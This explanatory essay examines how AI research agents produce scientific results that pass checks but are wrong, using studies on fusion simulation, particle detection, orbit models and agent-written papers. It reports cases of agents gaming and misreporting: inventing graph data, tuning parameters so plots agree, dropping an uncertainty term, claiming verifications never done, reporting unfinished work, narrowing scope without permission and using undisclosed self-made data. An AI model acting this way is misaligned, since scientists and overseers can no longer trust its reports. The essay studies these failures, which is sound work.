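Passing a test can also show less than the test's name suggests. One task in the same set was meant to involve solving the equations of fluid flow, but agents could pass it without a working solver, so high scores were not evidence that they could write one. *AInsteinBench* (2025) describes a similar problem in established scientific software, where a change can pass the tests without fixing the scientific fault because the tests check only surface behaviour or allow too much numerical error. In ordinary software, *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) found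 changes that passed a project's tests but fixed a bug in only some of the places it occurred.

### A missing term in a fusion simulation

A check can also share a blind spot with the source of the work. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (Bhave, Simon and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from work at Idaho National Laboratory on TMAP8, a program that simulates how tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, moves through fusion reactor materials. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 had to add a published model of how tritium escapes from a neutron-damaged lithium ceramic.

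The damage creates defects that trap tritium. As the material heats up, the defects heal and release it. The agent left out the term for this release, which was also missing from one of the original paper's equations. As a result, the simulation overestimated the trapped tritium and did not respond properly to the healing. The program was still valid and looked physically plausible. Critical human review and extensive testing exposed the mistake, which automated checks alone had not caught.

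Checking against the paper's equation could not have revealed the missing term, because it was missing there too. The reviewers had to know, or work out, what happens to tritium when a defect disappears. Bhave and colleagues conclude that independent human review is necessary because people can reason beyond the source document. The case supports the slightly broader conclusion that a check needs information from outside the source, which another model or an experiment could in principle provide.

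A second agent, running on GPT-5.4, had to read data points off a published graph. It ignored some points and made up others without expressing any doubt. People eventually read the graph by hand. Any later comparison with the agent's numbers would have tested the simulation against invented measurements.

### Whether human science is any different

Human scientists also rely on partial checks. *scicode-lint* (2026), which looks for methodological errors in the code behind published papers, cites evidence going back to 1997 that scientific software often contains errors. Bhave and colleagues cite an analysis that found more than 100 invented references in 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Each paper's authors and several reviewers had missed them.

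Repeated tries also raise the chance of a false finding when people do the research. If a treatment has no effect, a statistical test at the usual 5 percent level will wrongly find an effect in 5 percent of analyses. A researcher who runs five independent analyses of such a treatment and reports any that shows an effect has a 23 percent chance of reporting a false finding.

Agents have reduced the work needed for another attempt. An experienced contributor had needed four to five days to add a comparable test case to TMAP8, while someone who knew little about the particular physical model took about six hours with an agent. Bhave and colleagues stress that this was not a controlled comparison. An agent that can run five analyses in an afternoon can also run 50, and at a 5 percent error rate, 50 independent analyses would give at least one false finding 92 percent of the time. Extra attempts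 do little harm with a proof checker, because its false pass rate is close to zero.

Some checks are more independent than others. A referee from another laboratory has usually learned from different colleagues and made different mistakes, whereas the same model may write the code, the tests and the review. Human referees are not fully independent either, because those in the same field read the same textbooks and trust the same results. The false claim in Walter's 1986 proof went uncorrected by specialists for decades.

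A false claim can also damage a scientist's reputation, while a model has no career to lose. Having a career at stake doesn't always make scientists more reliable, though, because they may need a positive result to keep their jobs. Under the rules that Bhave and colleagues propose, the person who directs an agent is the author of the work and is responsible for it. A different person, not an agent, must verify it.

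Software can record every attempt an agent makes, including those that a human researcher might forget or prefer not to mention. Readers could then see whether a result passed on its first attempt or its fiftieth. But they would need the full record. Bhave and colleagues found that when a model summarised its own logs, the summaries shortened or obscured the account of how it had made its decisions.

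## Whether a correct result survives a change of conditions

A check covers only the conditions tested. Suppose a model times a pendulum released from 5° and from 10° and finds almost the same period. It might explain that the bob moves faster on a wider swing, which makes up for the longer path. Or it might explain that, at small angles, the force pulling the bob back is nearly proportional to its distance from the lowest point. Both explanations fit the measurements, but only the second gives a reason to expect a different period at large angles, where the proportionality breaks down. The period for a release from 90° is 18 percent longer than for a small swing.

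Mechanism fidelity is whether the explanation for a result is correct, as distinct from the result itself. A wrong explanation may do no harm within the tested range. It starts to matter after a regime shift, a change in conditions such as a new distance, energy or material. Researchers then have only the explanation to predict results from, and a wrong one will mislead them.

### Telling muons from electrons in ice

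In *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Eulig (2026) gave research agents a problem in which the result and the reason for it could be checked separately. The agents worked with a simulation of a light detector in glacial ice. Muons and electrons give off a flash of Cherenkov light when they travel through ice faster than light travels through it. The agents had to find out whether the arrival times of the photons at a single detector could show whether a muon or an electron had passed.

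A muon travels in a straight line and emits light at a fixed angle. The detector receives direct light from only a short stretch of the muon's track, and that light arrives within a few nanoseconds. Scattered light, and light from electrons that the muon knocks loose, arrives later. An electron sets off a compact shower of particles whose light arrives over about 10 nanoseconds. A larger share of the light should therefore arrive at the very start in muon events than in electron events.

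The absolute early-light fraction measures that share:

early fraction = (photons arriving less than W after the first one) / (all photons in the event)

Here W is a fixed time, and about one nanosecond works best. If an event has 20 photons and seven of them, counting the first, arrive within that nanosecond, its early fraction is 0.35.

Each agent could simulate 50 events at a time, with the particle passing 10 to 25 metres from the detector. Eulig used four prompts and ran each five times with Claude Opus 4.6, once with Gemini 2.5 Flash and once with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last two columns show the number of runs in which an agent reached a correct result but defended it with a wrong mechanism.

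| Prompt | What it added to the question | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | Nothing about method | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Procedure | Five required steps, including a section on what could be wrong | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| Formula | The early fraction and the physics behind it | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Misleading background | One partly true claim and one false one | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |

That makes 4 of 20 runs with Claude and 3 of 8 with Gemini. A result counted as correct if Eulig could reproduce it from the agent's own data at the distances the agent presented as evidence, which is a fairly lenient standard. Of the 15 Claude agents without the formula prompt, only three found a timing measure that worked across the tested range. All three had the misleading background, which included a request to compute the early fraction.

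### A window that stretched

None of the five unguided Claude agents settled on the absolute early fraction. Three computed a different version alongside their main measure, with a window covering the first 20 to 25 percent of the time between each event's first and last photons.

At 10 metres this relative fraction separated the particles well, averaging 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, but at 25 metres it was 0.51 for both. The agents said the fraction was higher for electrons at close range because their compact shower gives a sharper burst of early light. Eulig computed the absolute fraction from the same events and found that it was higher for muons instead, at 0.37 compared with 0.17 for electrons at 10 metres, and 0.28 compared with 0.14 at 17 metres.

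The relative window produced the misleading result because electron events were much brighter. At 10 metres the median electron event had 114 photons and the median muon event had 14. With more photons, one is more likely to arrive very late, and a single late photon lengthens the window. If the last photon of an electron event arrives after 80 nanoseconds, the window is a quarter of that, or 20 nanoseconds, and captures nearly all of a burst that lasts 10 nanoseconds. If the last photon of a muon event arrives after 24 nanoseconds, the window is only six nanoseconds long and misses more of the light. At 25 metres both particles produced about four photons per event, and the difference disappeared.

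So the agents had largely measured brightness but interpreted it as timing. They could have tested the timing explanation by comparing electron and muon events with equal numbers of photons. If electrons had the sharper early burst, electron events would still have scored higher.

The three agents noticed that the separation faded with distance, and they limited their claims accordingly. They correctly identified where their measure worked but misunderstood why it worked there.

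The tie at 25 metres is weaker evidence against them than it seems, because the absolute fraction nearly ties there too. It averaged 0.43 for muons and 0.42 for electrons over about 500 events of each kind. Eulig attributes this to the lack of light. The first photon always counts as early, so with only four photons the fraction can't fall below 0.25 for either particle. The result at 10 and 17 metres, where muons clearly had more early light, is better evidence.

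### Rejecting one error and defending another

With the procedure prompt, none of the five Claude agents defended a correct result with a wrong mechanism, but four of them offered no mechanism at all for their final choice. These four had computed early fractions with windows of 5 to 200 nanoseconds, too wide to isolate the first burst, and then switched to counting photons or to a statistical classifier. Two of the five correctly described the late light from knocked-loose electrons but did not choose the narrow window that this description implies.

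Agents offered no mechanism in seven of the 28 runs, and another seven runs used the formula prompt. In the other 14, the agent had to explain its own choice of measure. The explanation was wrong in eight of these runs. The result was still correct in seven of the eight and failed in the other.

The misleading background included the claim that electrons produce more early light than muons. All five Claude agents computed the fraction of early light and rejected the claim. One of them then recommended using the spread of arrival times instead, writing that the geometry of a muon's track spreads the light over 10 to 15 nanoseconds. But its own table gave a spread of 6.73 nanoseconds for muons at 10 metres, barely more than the 6.52 for electrons.

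The spread did separate the particles at 20 and 25 metres, but for a different reason than the agent gave. When Eulig removed the latest 5 percent of photons from each event, the average spread for muons at 25 metres fell from 11.4 to 5.0 nanoseconds. A few late photons caused most of the spread, and the agent's explanation, based on track geometry, does not account for this. The agent had tested the claim in its prompt against the data, but it did not test its own explanation that way.

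### Checking the reason at another distance

Eulig proposes a regime-shift check that anyone can run on an agent's report:

1. Find the agent's explanation for its result.
2. Work out which way a comparison should go under conditions that the agent did not use to support the explanation.
3. Look up the data for those conditions, or run one more simulation.
4. If the prediction fails, send the claim to a person for review.

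For the claim about muon tracks, the geometry predicts a clearly wider spread for muons than for electrons at 10 metres. The agent's table shows almost no difference, so the check flags the claim. This is external feedback because the answer comes from the simulator. A judge model that read only the report could find the explanation convincing.

The check flagged four of the seven wrong mechanisms. The other three used a relative window, and Eulig caught them by recomputing the absolute fraction, which requires knowing a good measure in advance. Eulig also designed both checks after classifying the runs, so catching all seven is weak evidence of how many new cases they would catch. A wrong explanation will also pass if it happens to predict the results correctly under the new conditions.

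Random variation can also make the check reject a correct explanation. At 25 metres, 11 of 26 single runs of 50 events put muons and electrons in the wrong order on the absolute early fraction, so a check that compared only the order in one such run would have rejected the correct explanation 42 percent of the time.

One of the seven cases may involve this problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash called the wider spread of muon light "a robust indicator", although its own run at 25 metres showed the reverse. It attributed that result to scattering and kept its conclusion. When Eulig combined many runs, muons did have the wider spread at 25 metres, so the contrary result was probably due to chance. The agent still had no good grounds for dismissing it, but if a check had flagged the contradiction, the sensible response would have been to collect more data.

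The study is also limited to one simulated task, and Eulig alone classified the runs after seeing them. Three of the five open-ended runs produced a wrong mechanism, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. The Gemini agents also ran in different software. Eulig therefore claims only that the failure exists, not that it is common. Eulig also accepts that checking results is enough when a method will be used only under the conditions it was tested in. For example, a detector that measured only particles passing 10 metres away could safely use the relative window.

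*DiscoverPhysics* tests a similar distinction on more tasks. Its agents investigated 22 simulated worlds with invented physics, such as invisible particles or gravity that weakens unusually fast. Each agent submitted a written explanation of the world's law and a program to predict how new particles would move. A judge model compared the explanation with a human-written rubric. Among 11 models, the one with the most accurate predictions did not have the best explanations, and it gained less from more rounds of experiments. Even the strongest agents passed only about half of the worlds, and they consistently failed where they had to uncover something hidden.

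### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would be because he knew that they move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity, which also applies to problems that don't involve planets. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

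The researchers trained a model on 10 million simulated sequences of positions, each from a different solar system. It used the same kind of network as language models but had only 109 million parameters and never saw text. Its predictions for new solar systems were excellent. A hundred steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth that of a method that assumes the planet doesn't move.

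To find out what the model had learned, they looked at how it generalised from a small number of examples:

1. They defined the state of a solar system as Newton would, by its masses, relative positions and relative velocities. These determine what happens next.
2. They created 100 small tasks. Each paired 100 orbits with numbers computed from their states by a simple formula, which differed from task to task.
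3. They trained a separate copy of the orbit model on each task.
4. Every copy then predicted the numbers for orbits outside its task.
5. They compared the predictions across the copies. If the model grouped orbits by their Newtonian state, orbits with similar states should have received similar predictions.

A hundred examples fit many possible formulas, so the test measures which similarities the model relies on when making predictions, not whether it finds one right answer for each orbit. The orbit model often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

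A more direct test used the force of gravity. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues trained the model further on examples of the correct force and had it predict the rest. They then ran a program that searches for a short formula to fit the predictions. For five samples of solar systems, it found five different formulas, all of them nonsense. In three of the five, the force did not depend on distance.

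The search program was able to find Newton's law, and did so every time with a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities. But that method had a much easier job than the orbit model, which had to work out the state from positions. A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so no model could infer the force from the positions alone. Vafa and colleagues therefore included two correct force values from each test system in the training data. After that, only the distance changed within a system. A version with two bodies of similar mass failed as well.

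They say the model behaves as if it built a different law for each sample. A simpler explanation for the five formulas might be that no short formula fits the predictions, so the search program could return a different poor fit each time. Either way, the model had not learned to use Newton's law.

A small test of o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also gave mostly poor results. The models received a planet's position at 450 times and the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the other 440 forces. The prompt did not say that the numbers were forces. In the printed example, multiplying each known force by the squared distance gives nearly the same number each time, so a model that recognised the inverse-square law could have divided that number by the squared distance to get the missing forces. The failure shows that the models didn't recognise the law in unlabelled data, but not that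 they didn't know it.

### Kepler's model and Newton's in the same network

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the orbit model's failure to how it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own symbol. At the start of training, the model represented neighbouring bins as no more related than distant ones. It only partly learned which bins were close together, so it couldn't reliably measure the distances needed to compute gravity.

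Liu and colleagues trained new models on ordinary coordinates, adding noise so that small prediction errors would not build up. They also varied how many past positions a model could use, then tested whether a linear formula could recover physical quantities from the model's internal values.

With 100 past positions, the dimensions of the ellipse were almost perfectly recoverable and the force less so, but with only two positions the reverse was true. Two positions are enough for Newton's method because they give the planet's location and velocity. With a longer record, a model can fit an ellipse and continue the curve.

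The models given more positions predicted orbits better, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. Anyone choosing a model by accuracy would therefore have picked one that resembled Kepler's account.

This is good evidence that the original failure was not inherent to this kind of network. But the restriction to two positions builds in a fact about Newtonian mechanics that a researcher studying an unknown law would not know. The simplified orbits also used one fixed value for the strength of the central body's gravity, so the model did not have to infer different stellar masses. The recovery test shows that the network contains information about force, but does not show that the network uses it. Liu and colleagues expect the Newtonian version to perform better under conditions outside its training data, but present this as speculation.

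### Defining a concept and using it

Unlike the orbit model, a language model can state Newton's law when asked. A correct statement from a person is decent evidence of understanding, which is why examiners ask for definitions. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) question whether the same inference works for language models.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" argues that a few questions can test whether a person understands a concept because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it incorrectly and also write poems with that pattern. A well-chosen set of questions, which the paper calls a keystone, rules out every misunderstanding that people have. If models misunderstand concepts in other ways, they can answer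 the same questions correctly and still have the concept wrong. The paper calls this a potemkin, after the villages with false fronts.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. After defining a concept correctly, a model had to recognise examples of it, produce its own, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit the concept. GPT-4o once explained a rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then said that the word did not rhyme.

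The overall failure rates were 55 percent for recognising examples and 40 percent each for producing and editing them. The recognition rate is scaled so that random guessing gives a failure rate of 100 percent, so the models got about 27 percent of those questions wrong. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was not clearly better than the others.

Mancoridis and colleagues also had models produce an example, or a deliberate non-example, of a concept and then judge it in a separate conversation. On average, the judgment conflicted with the original answer about 11 percent of the time. The rate was under 2 percent for o3-mini, a reasoning model, and 32 percent for GPT-4o, though a model's answers can be consistent and still be wrong.

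*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical blog post, objects that the study has no human comparison group. Students also memorise definitions they can't apply, so the claim that no person would show this pattern needs evidence. This criticism of the claim about people is fair, but the post still accepts the results as some evidence that models generalise poorly. The post also criticises the doubling of error rates and halves all of them. However, the original paper reports doubling only the rates for tasks where guessing is right half the time, so the 40 percent rates for producing and editing examples seem to need no correction.

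There seems to be no direct repeat of the experiment on newer models, but several related tests have found a similar gap:

- *CORE* (2025) reports that after failing a mathematics exercise, models could usually still recite the correct definition of the concept it tested.
- *Beyond Naïve Prompting* (2025) tested whether models could use written context to improve a numerical forecast. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best, but they both explained the effect correctly and improved the forecast only 75 percent of the time. No model improved a forecast after explaining the effect wrongly.
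- *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares recognising what a person believes with using that belief to predict or judge behaviour. On one benchmark the gap was 21 to 72 percentage points. Extra context or further training closed part of it.
- *KLEAR* (2026) gave eight models the knowledge that a set of Korean questions required. On the questions that were hardest to apply it to, they still got between 6 and 37 percent wrong.

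These tests measure different things, so they can't show whether the gap has narrowed over time, but they do show that it wasn't limited to the models of 2024. The gap can also be reversed. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) finds that models notice when a term appears in the wrong context but are unreliable at judging its definition.

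In the earlier experiment in ice, two agents described the late light correctly but then chose windows too wide to use it. A reader who judged their work by the explanation would have overestimated the method.

### What the tests say about understanding

Recent mathematical results are hard to explain if models match new problems to familiar ones and fail when the resemblance is misleading, which is one reading of these experiments. For example, the OpenAI proof that Douglas, Gross and colleagues reviewed settled the open question of whether quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, so the model had no earlier proof to copy. Unlike a successful measurement, a valid proof has no untested range, because it covers every case the theorem describes. Its steps are also the reasons for the result, so a proof checker checks the reasons as well as the result.

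But a proof checker rejects every faulty step, and the agents in the ice simulation had no similar check on their explanations. The same model could therefore give sound reasons in mathematics and unsound ones in physics.

Some of the disagreement comes from treating understanding as all or nothing. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) argues that understanding comes in degrees and requires more than the ability to predict. On this account, Kepler understood something about orbits and Newton understood more, because Newton's law explained Kepler's ellipses. A model that fits ellipses would then have a limited understanding of planets rather than none.

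A more practical view is that "understanding" can only mean staying right as the tests cover more conditions. Teachers judge students by setting them unfamiliar problems, without examining their brains. If a model's explanations kept predicting the outcome under every new condition anyone tried, it would be hard to say what the model still lacked. The orbit tests and the regime-shift check fit this view, since both measure how a model performs on new cases.

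Choosing the new cases is difficult. Teachers know from long experience which questions expose a person's misunderstanding. If models misunderstand in other ways, as Mancoridis and colleagues argue, those questions may miss the problem, and many more tests of the same kind may not help. Ten more tests of the Kidd–Fogg pendulum formula below 90° would reveal less than one test at 150°, and a researcher who knows why the formula works at small angles would know to test it there.

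## Scientific papers that look right and are wrong

In the last two weeks of December 2025, Matthew Schwartz, a professor of physics at Harvard, supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a research calculation in particle physics. *Vibe physics* (2026), Schwartz's account of the project, lists the errors and how they were found. Schwartz had picked a calculation that an expert could do alone, so he could check every step, which most readers of a finished paper can't do.

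### A particle-physics paper in two weeks

When electrons and positrons collide at high energy, they produce a spray of particles. The C-parameter is a number that describes the spray's shape, and experiments have measured very precisely how often each value occurs. Physicists predict this distribution with approximations, but the usual ones fail at a kink in it called the Sudakov shoulder. Schwartz wanted a prediction that works there.

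Schwartz first asked the leading models to write the whole paper from one prompt, and they all failed. In the main attempt, Claude followed a plan of 102 tasks. Schwartz gave it instructions only in writing, never edited its files, and supplied no calculations except some by GPT and Gemini. By the end of the third day, Claude had a 20-page draft with equations, plots and references that looked professional until Schwartz read it closely.

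Schwartz found the first serious problem by questioning a term, ln 3, that seemed wrong. Claude replied that it had been "just masking the problem". It had adjusted parameters to make plots agree instead of looking for the errors. Schwartz describes this as faking results in the hope that nobody would notice. The exchange is good evidence of what Claude did, but not of a motive.

After a few more days of corrections, Schwartz asked Claude to check again, and it found nothing wrong. Claude then produced a plot with a band around the curve showing the prediction's uncertainty. Schwartz had asked for three sources of uncertainty, but Claude dropped one that it judged too large, then adjusted the curve to make it smoother. The plot looked just as a physicist would hope, and Schwartz decided to check every step personally.

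That check exposed an error at the start of the paper, in its central equation. The equation, called a factorization formula, splits the prediction into parts that physicists can calculate separately, and every later result depended on it. Claude had carried the formula over from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz missed the error at first because the formula looked natural, and needed hours to confirm that it was wrong. Claude fixed it after a single instruction to derive the faulty part from first principles. As in the earlier experiments on finding and fixing errors, the model could fix the problem once someone had located it.

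Claude also didn't know which checks to run. Schwartz named the standard ones, such as expanding the new formula to see whether it reproduces simpler known results. Each took Claude about five minutes and revealed bugs in the equations or the code. But Claude sometimes wrote that it had verified a result without checking it. Schwartz asked it to confirm one expansion, read the "verification" documents it produced, and found coefficients that were not in the paper.

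GPT and Gemini also checked Claude's detailed calculations. The models caught some of one another's errors, and Schwartz took agreement among all three as a good sign. But in a few cases all three missed terms. For example, none of them correctly applied a standard procedure for removing infinities, and they could not explain a leftover log(4π). Checking units can't catch a stray constant like this. Schwartz found the missing terms by going through the calculations.

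The paper came out on January 5, 2026, after 110 drafts. It contains a new factorization theorem and predictions that experiments can test, and other physicists have started to use it. Schwartz estimates that the same work would have taken three to five months without AI. The correct final plot looks similar to the one that Claude had smoothed, so a reader who saw only the plots could not have told which was right.

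This is one expert's account of one calculation, so it gives no error rate. It was published by the company that makes Claude, and the model is a year old. Some of the same faults appear in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026), which describes four attempts to have agents write machine-learning papers without help. Three failed, and one passed review by people and models at a venue for AI-written papers. The recurring faults included falling back on defaults from training data and declaring success despite obvious failures.

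### An idea from GPT-5 in a physics journal

Schwartz found the errors before publication, but in another case the objections came afterwards. The physicist Steve Hsu announced that the peer-reviewed journal *Physics Letters B* had published an article based on original work by GPT-5. Another physicist, Jonathan Oppenheim, examined the article and concluded that its central idea was wrong. In his blog post *Theoretical Physics Slop*, Peter Woit quotes Oppenheim's warning about papers that pass peer review "because they look technically correct".

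Commenters on the post disagreed about how bad the article was. One, who had not read it in detail, thought Woit's word "nonsense" was too harsh and was not what Oppenheim meant. Another defended the word, arguing that the article sets out to show one thing but uses criteria for showing something else. If that is right, the conclusion could be wrong even if every line of algebra is correct, much as Lean can accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

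The evidence here is weaker than in Schwartz's case, where Claude corrected the errors after Schwartz pointed them out. Oppenheim and the journal's referees reached opposite conclusions, and publication doesn't show who was mistaken. Someone would have to settle the technical argument to know that.

According to a third commenter, Hsu described GPT-5's part in the idea in a separate paper, while the journal article's acknowledgments mention only minor uses of AI. If so, someone who read only the article would have had no particular reason to look for the kind of error Schwartz found, a formula that looks natural but belongs to a different problem.

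### 135 papers on 15 open problems

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, provide the best available count of how often models write papers like these. They asked ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. This gave 15 open problems that an agent could tackle on a computer, in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. The scientists also helped write the conditions that a good follow-up would have to meet.

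Nine agents each attempted every problem, producing 135 papers. They knew all the conditions in advance and had the original paper, its code and data, internet access, and no time limit. When an agent stopped, the researchers could relaunch it to review and continue its work, for up to five rounds or until it judged the work complete. The experiment therefore also tested self-correction on long tasks.

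A judge model, GPT-6 Astra, graded each paper four times on three conditions: integrity (the paper matched the work behind it), completeness (the required files and records were there), and sufficiency (the research met the scientist's standard). None of the 135 papers met all three, and 114 failed on integrity.

| Agent | Integrity criteria passed | Papers passing all of them | Papers passing at least 90% | Completeness and sufficiency criteria passed |
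|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 11 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 83.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 4 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 6 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 74.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 60.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7% | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 51.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 66.8% |
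| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 52.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 44.3% |

The agents varied widely. GPT-6 Astra passed every integrity criterion on 11 of its 15 papers, while six of the nine agents didn't do so on any paper. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 90 percent of the criteria and its predecessor, Opus 5, passed 60 percent, so an average over all nine agents is a poor guide to how the newest ones perform.

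The text did not match the code in 90 papers, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence in 85, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not completed. Many of the mismatches look small. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) went through the judge's explanations and found one paper that reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, another that reported ten repeated runs when the agent had done nine, and a third that described a term in a model that the final simulation never used. A reader could not have spotted any of these errors from the paper alone.

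Lee and colleagues found no meaningful link between running time and quality when they compared papers by the same agent. Agents that ran longer than others on the same problem tended to do worse, but mainly because the weaker agents were also slower.

### A completeness check with a gap in it

Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs, a random sample from an earlier set of 105, to find out what had gone wrong. In 58, the agent checked its own work too leniently. It treated a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement, or accepted a result despite evidence against it. In 34 runs, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement but reported the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution instead of fixing the problem. In 21, it reduced the scope of the task without permission.

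Claude Fable 5 provides the clearest example of a lenient check. It planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings each, but the program it wrote to launch the experiments included them at only one setting, so four planned runs were missing. It then wrote a second program to check that every experiment had finished. This program took its list of experiments from the launcher rather than the plan, so it reported "41/41" runs complete and no missing outputs.

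The check correctly tested whether the listed runs had finished, but it could not detect a run missing from the list, so its false pass rate for such omissions was 100 percent. The agent kept relying on it in later reviews. Comparing the finished runs with the original plan would have revealed the omission.

A run by GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to judge. The agent's new method beat the baseline on one split of the data, but did worse than the baseline when fitted to all the data and when tried on three other materials. After many attempts to improve the method, the agent wrote a paper that reported these shortcomings. Lee and colleagues count this as giving up too early, because the scientist had asked for a method that worked. That is a fair grade on the task, but the paper isn't misleading, since the agent disclosed in it that the method had failed.

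Agents can do better when one of them is told to check the others' work. In the CRUX project's experiment with two unpublished papers, researchers found five cases of a subordinate agent inventing or misrepresenting a result. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports that the agent in charge, which had been explicitly told to double-check the others' work, caught all five before the final draft. The agents also dropped their initial, more marketable claims in favour of negative results, although seven of 11 people had predicted that they would cherry-pick. These results are encouraging, but they come from only two papers.

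### How much the grading explains

Strict grading accounts for part of the failure rate. The 135 papers were graded on 2,376 integrity criteria, about 18 per paper, and each paper had to pass all of its own. If the criteria were independent, an agent that passed 98 percent of them would get a perfect score on about two-thirds of its papers, and one that passed 90 percent would get a perfect score on about one in six. These figures are close to the results for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. An agent that passed 65 percent would almost never get a perfect score, but it would also fail about six criteria per paper.

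If a paper needs to pass only 90 percent of the integrity criteria, the number of passes rises from 21 to 31, and 104 papers still fail. All ten additional passes come from the three best agents. Some of their papers therefore narrowly missed the stricter threshold, but that threshold doesn't explain the failures of the six weakest agents.

The finding that no paper met all three conditions depends more on the rule. Required files or records, such as a plan timestamped to show that the agent wrote it before seeing the results, were inadequate in 128 papers. These gaps make a paper harder to check, but they don't make it wrong. On sufficiency alone, 12 papers passed at least 90 percent of the criteria.

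A second concern is that GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the highest-scoring competitor. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the papers again. Claude passed 12 on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. The sample deliberately included papers that had passed, so these rates don't apply to all 135, but the difference shows that the number of passes depends heavily on the judge.

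The ranking was more consistent, with both judges finding the fewest integrity failures in papers by OpenAI's agents, more in those by Anthropic's, and the most in those by open-weight agents. Claude was more lenient than the original judge towards all three groups, especially Anthropic's agents, though the extra leniency towards Anthropic's could be due to chance. GPT-6 Astra's lead is therefore unlikely to come only from favouring its own work.

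Lee and colleagues also asked the scientists to assess some of the papers without telling them which agent had written each one. The judge agreed with all their criticisms about whether a paper had achieved its goal, and with about 80 percent of the major criticisms they made as reviewers. These results support the grades for the science. They are less informative about the integrity grades, which depend on code and logs, because the scientists were given the papers to review. The comparison also started from the scientists' criticisms, so it can't show how often the judge objected to something a scientist would have accepted.

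The biggest gap in the study is that no human researchers attempted the same problems under the same rules. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a study that used software to recompute published statistics in psychology and found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers. Many human papers might therefore also fail an all-or-nothing audit of their code and logs. Without a human comparison, the benchmark shows that most of these agents' papers are unreliable, but not how much less reliable they are than human papers.

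### A test with a known ceiling

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for specific kinds of misconduct in two older research agents, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Each agent had to train a program to learn a hidden rule about sequences of coloured shapes. The researchers invented the task so that no model could have seen the answers during training.

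In one experiment, researchers secretly reversed the labels on 20 or 30 percent of the test examples. A program that had learned the rule perfectly would be marked wrong on those examples, so its accuracy should be at most about 80 or 70 percent. A much higher score would mean the agent had looked at the test answers or changed the test.

The AI Scientist v2 reported 100 percent accuracy in three of its 20 runs and 97.5 percent in another, without having looked at the answers. In these four runs and one other, it had used only part of the data or generated its own. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs. Neither of Agent Laboratory's two papers disclosed this, and the AI Scientist's papers sometimes didn't either. In one case, the reason recorded in the logs was to make training or prototyping faster.

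This finding is narrower than some later reports suggest. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* reports that Shah told a 2026 conference that the agents fabricated results when experiments did not go as expected. The preprint describes invented datasets rather than invented scores. An agent could have correctly measured 100 percent accuracy on data it had made itself, but the paper would still mislead readers into thinking the score came from the original test.

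A second experiment examined selective reporting. Researchers normally choose between methods using one set of data and keep a separate test set for the final measurement. If they instead choose the method with the best test score, their choice depends partly on luck. Suppose five methods all have a true accuracy of 70 percent. With 200 test examples, the best of the five will score about 74 percent on average. With 10,000 examples, the average is 70.5 percent, so the inflation shrinks as the test set grows.

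Luo and colleagues gave each system five finished experiments, ranked from best to worst, and recorded which one it chose to take forward. They then reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results now had the worst test score. A system that ignored the test scores would have made the same choice as before.

| Choice over 200 trials | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
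|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 49.0% |

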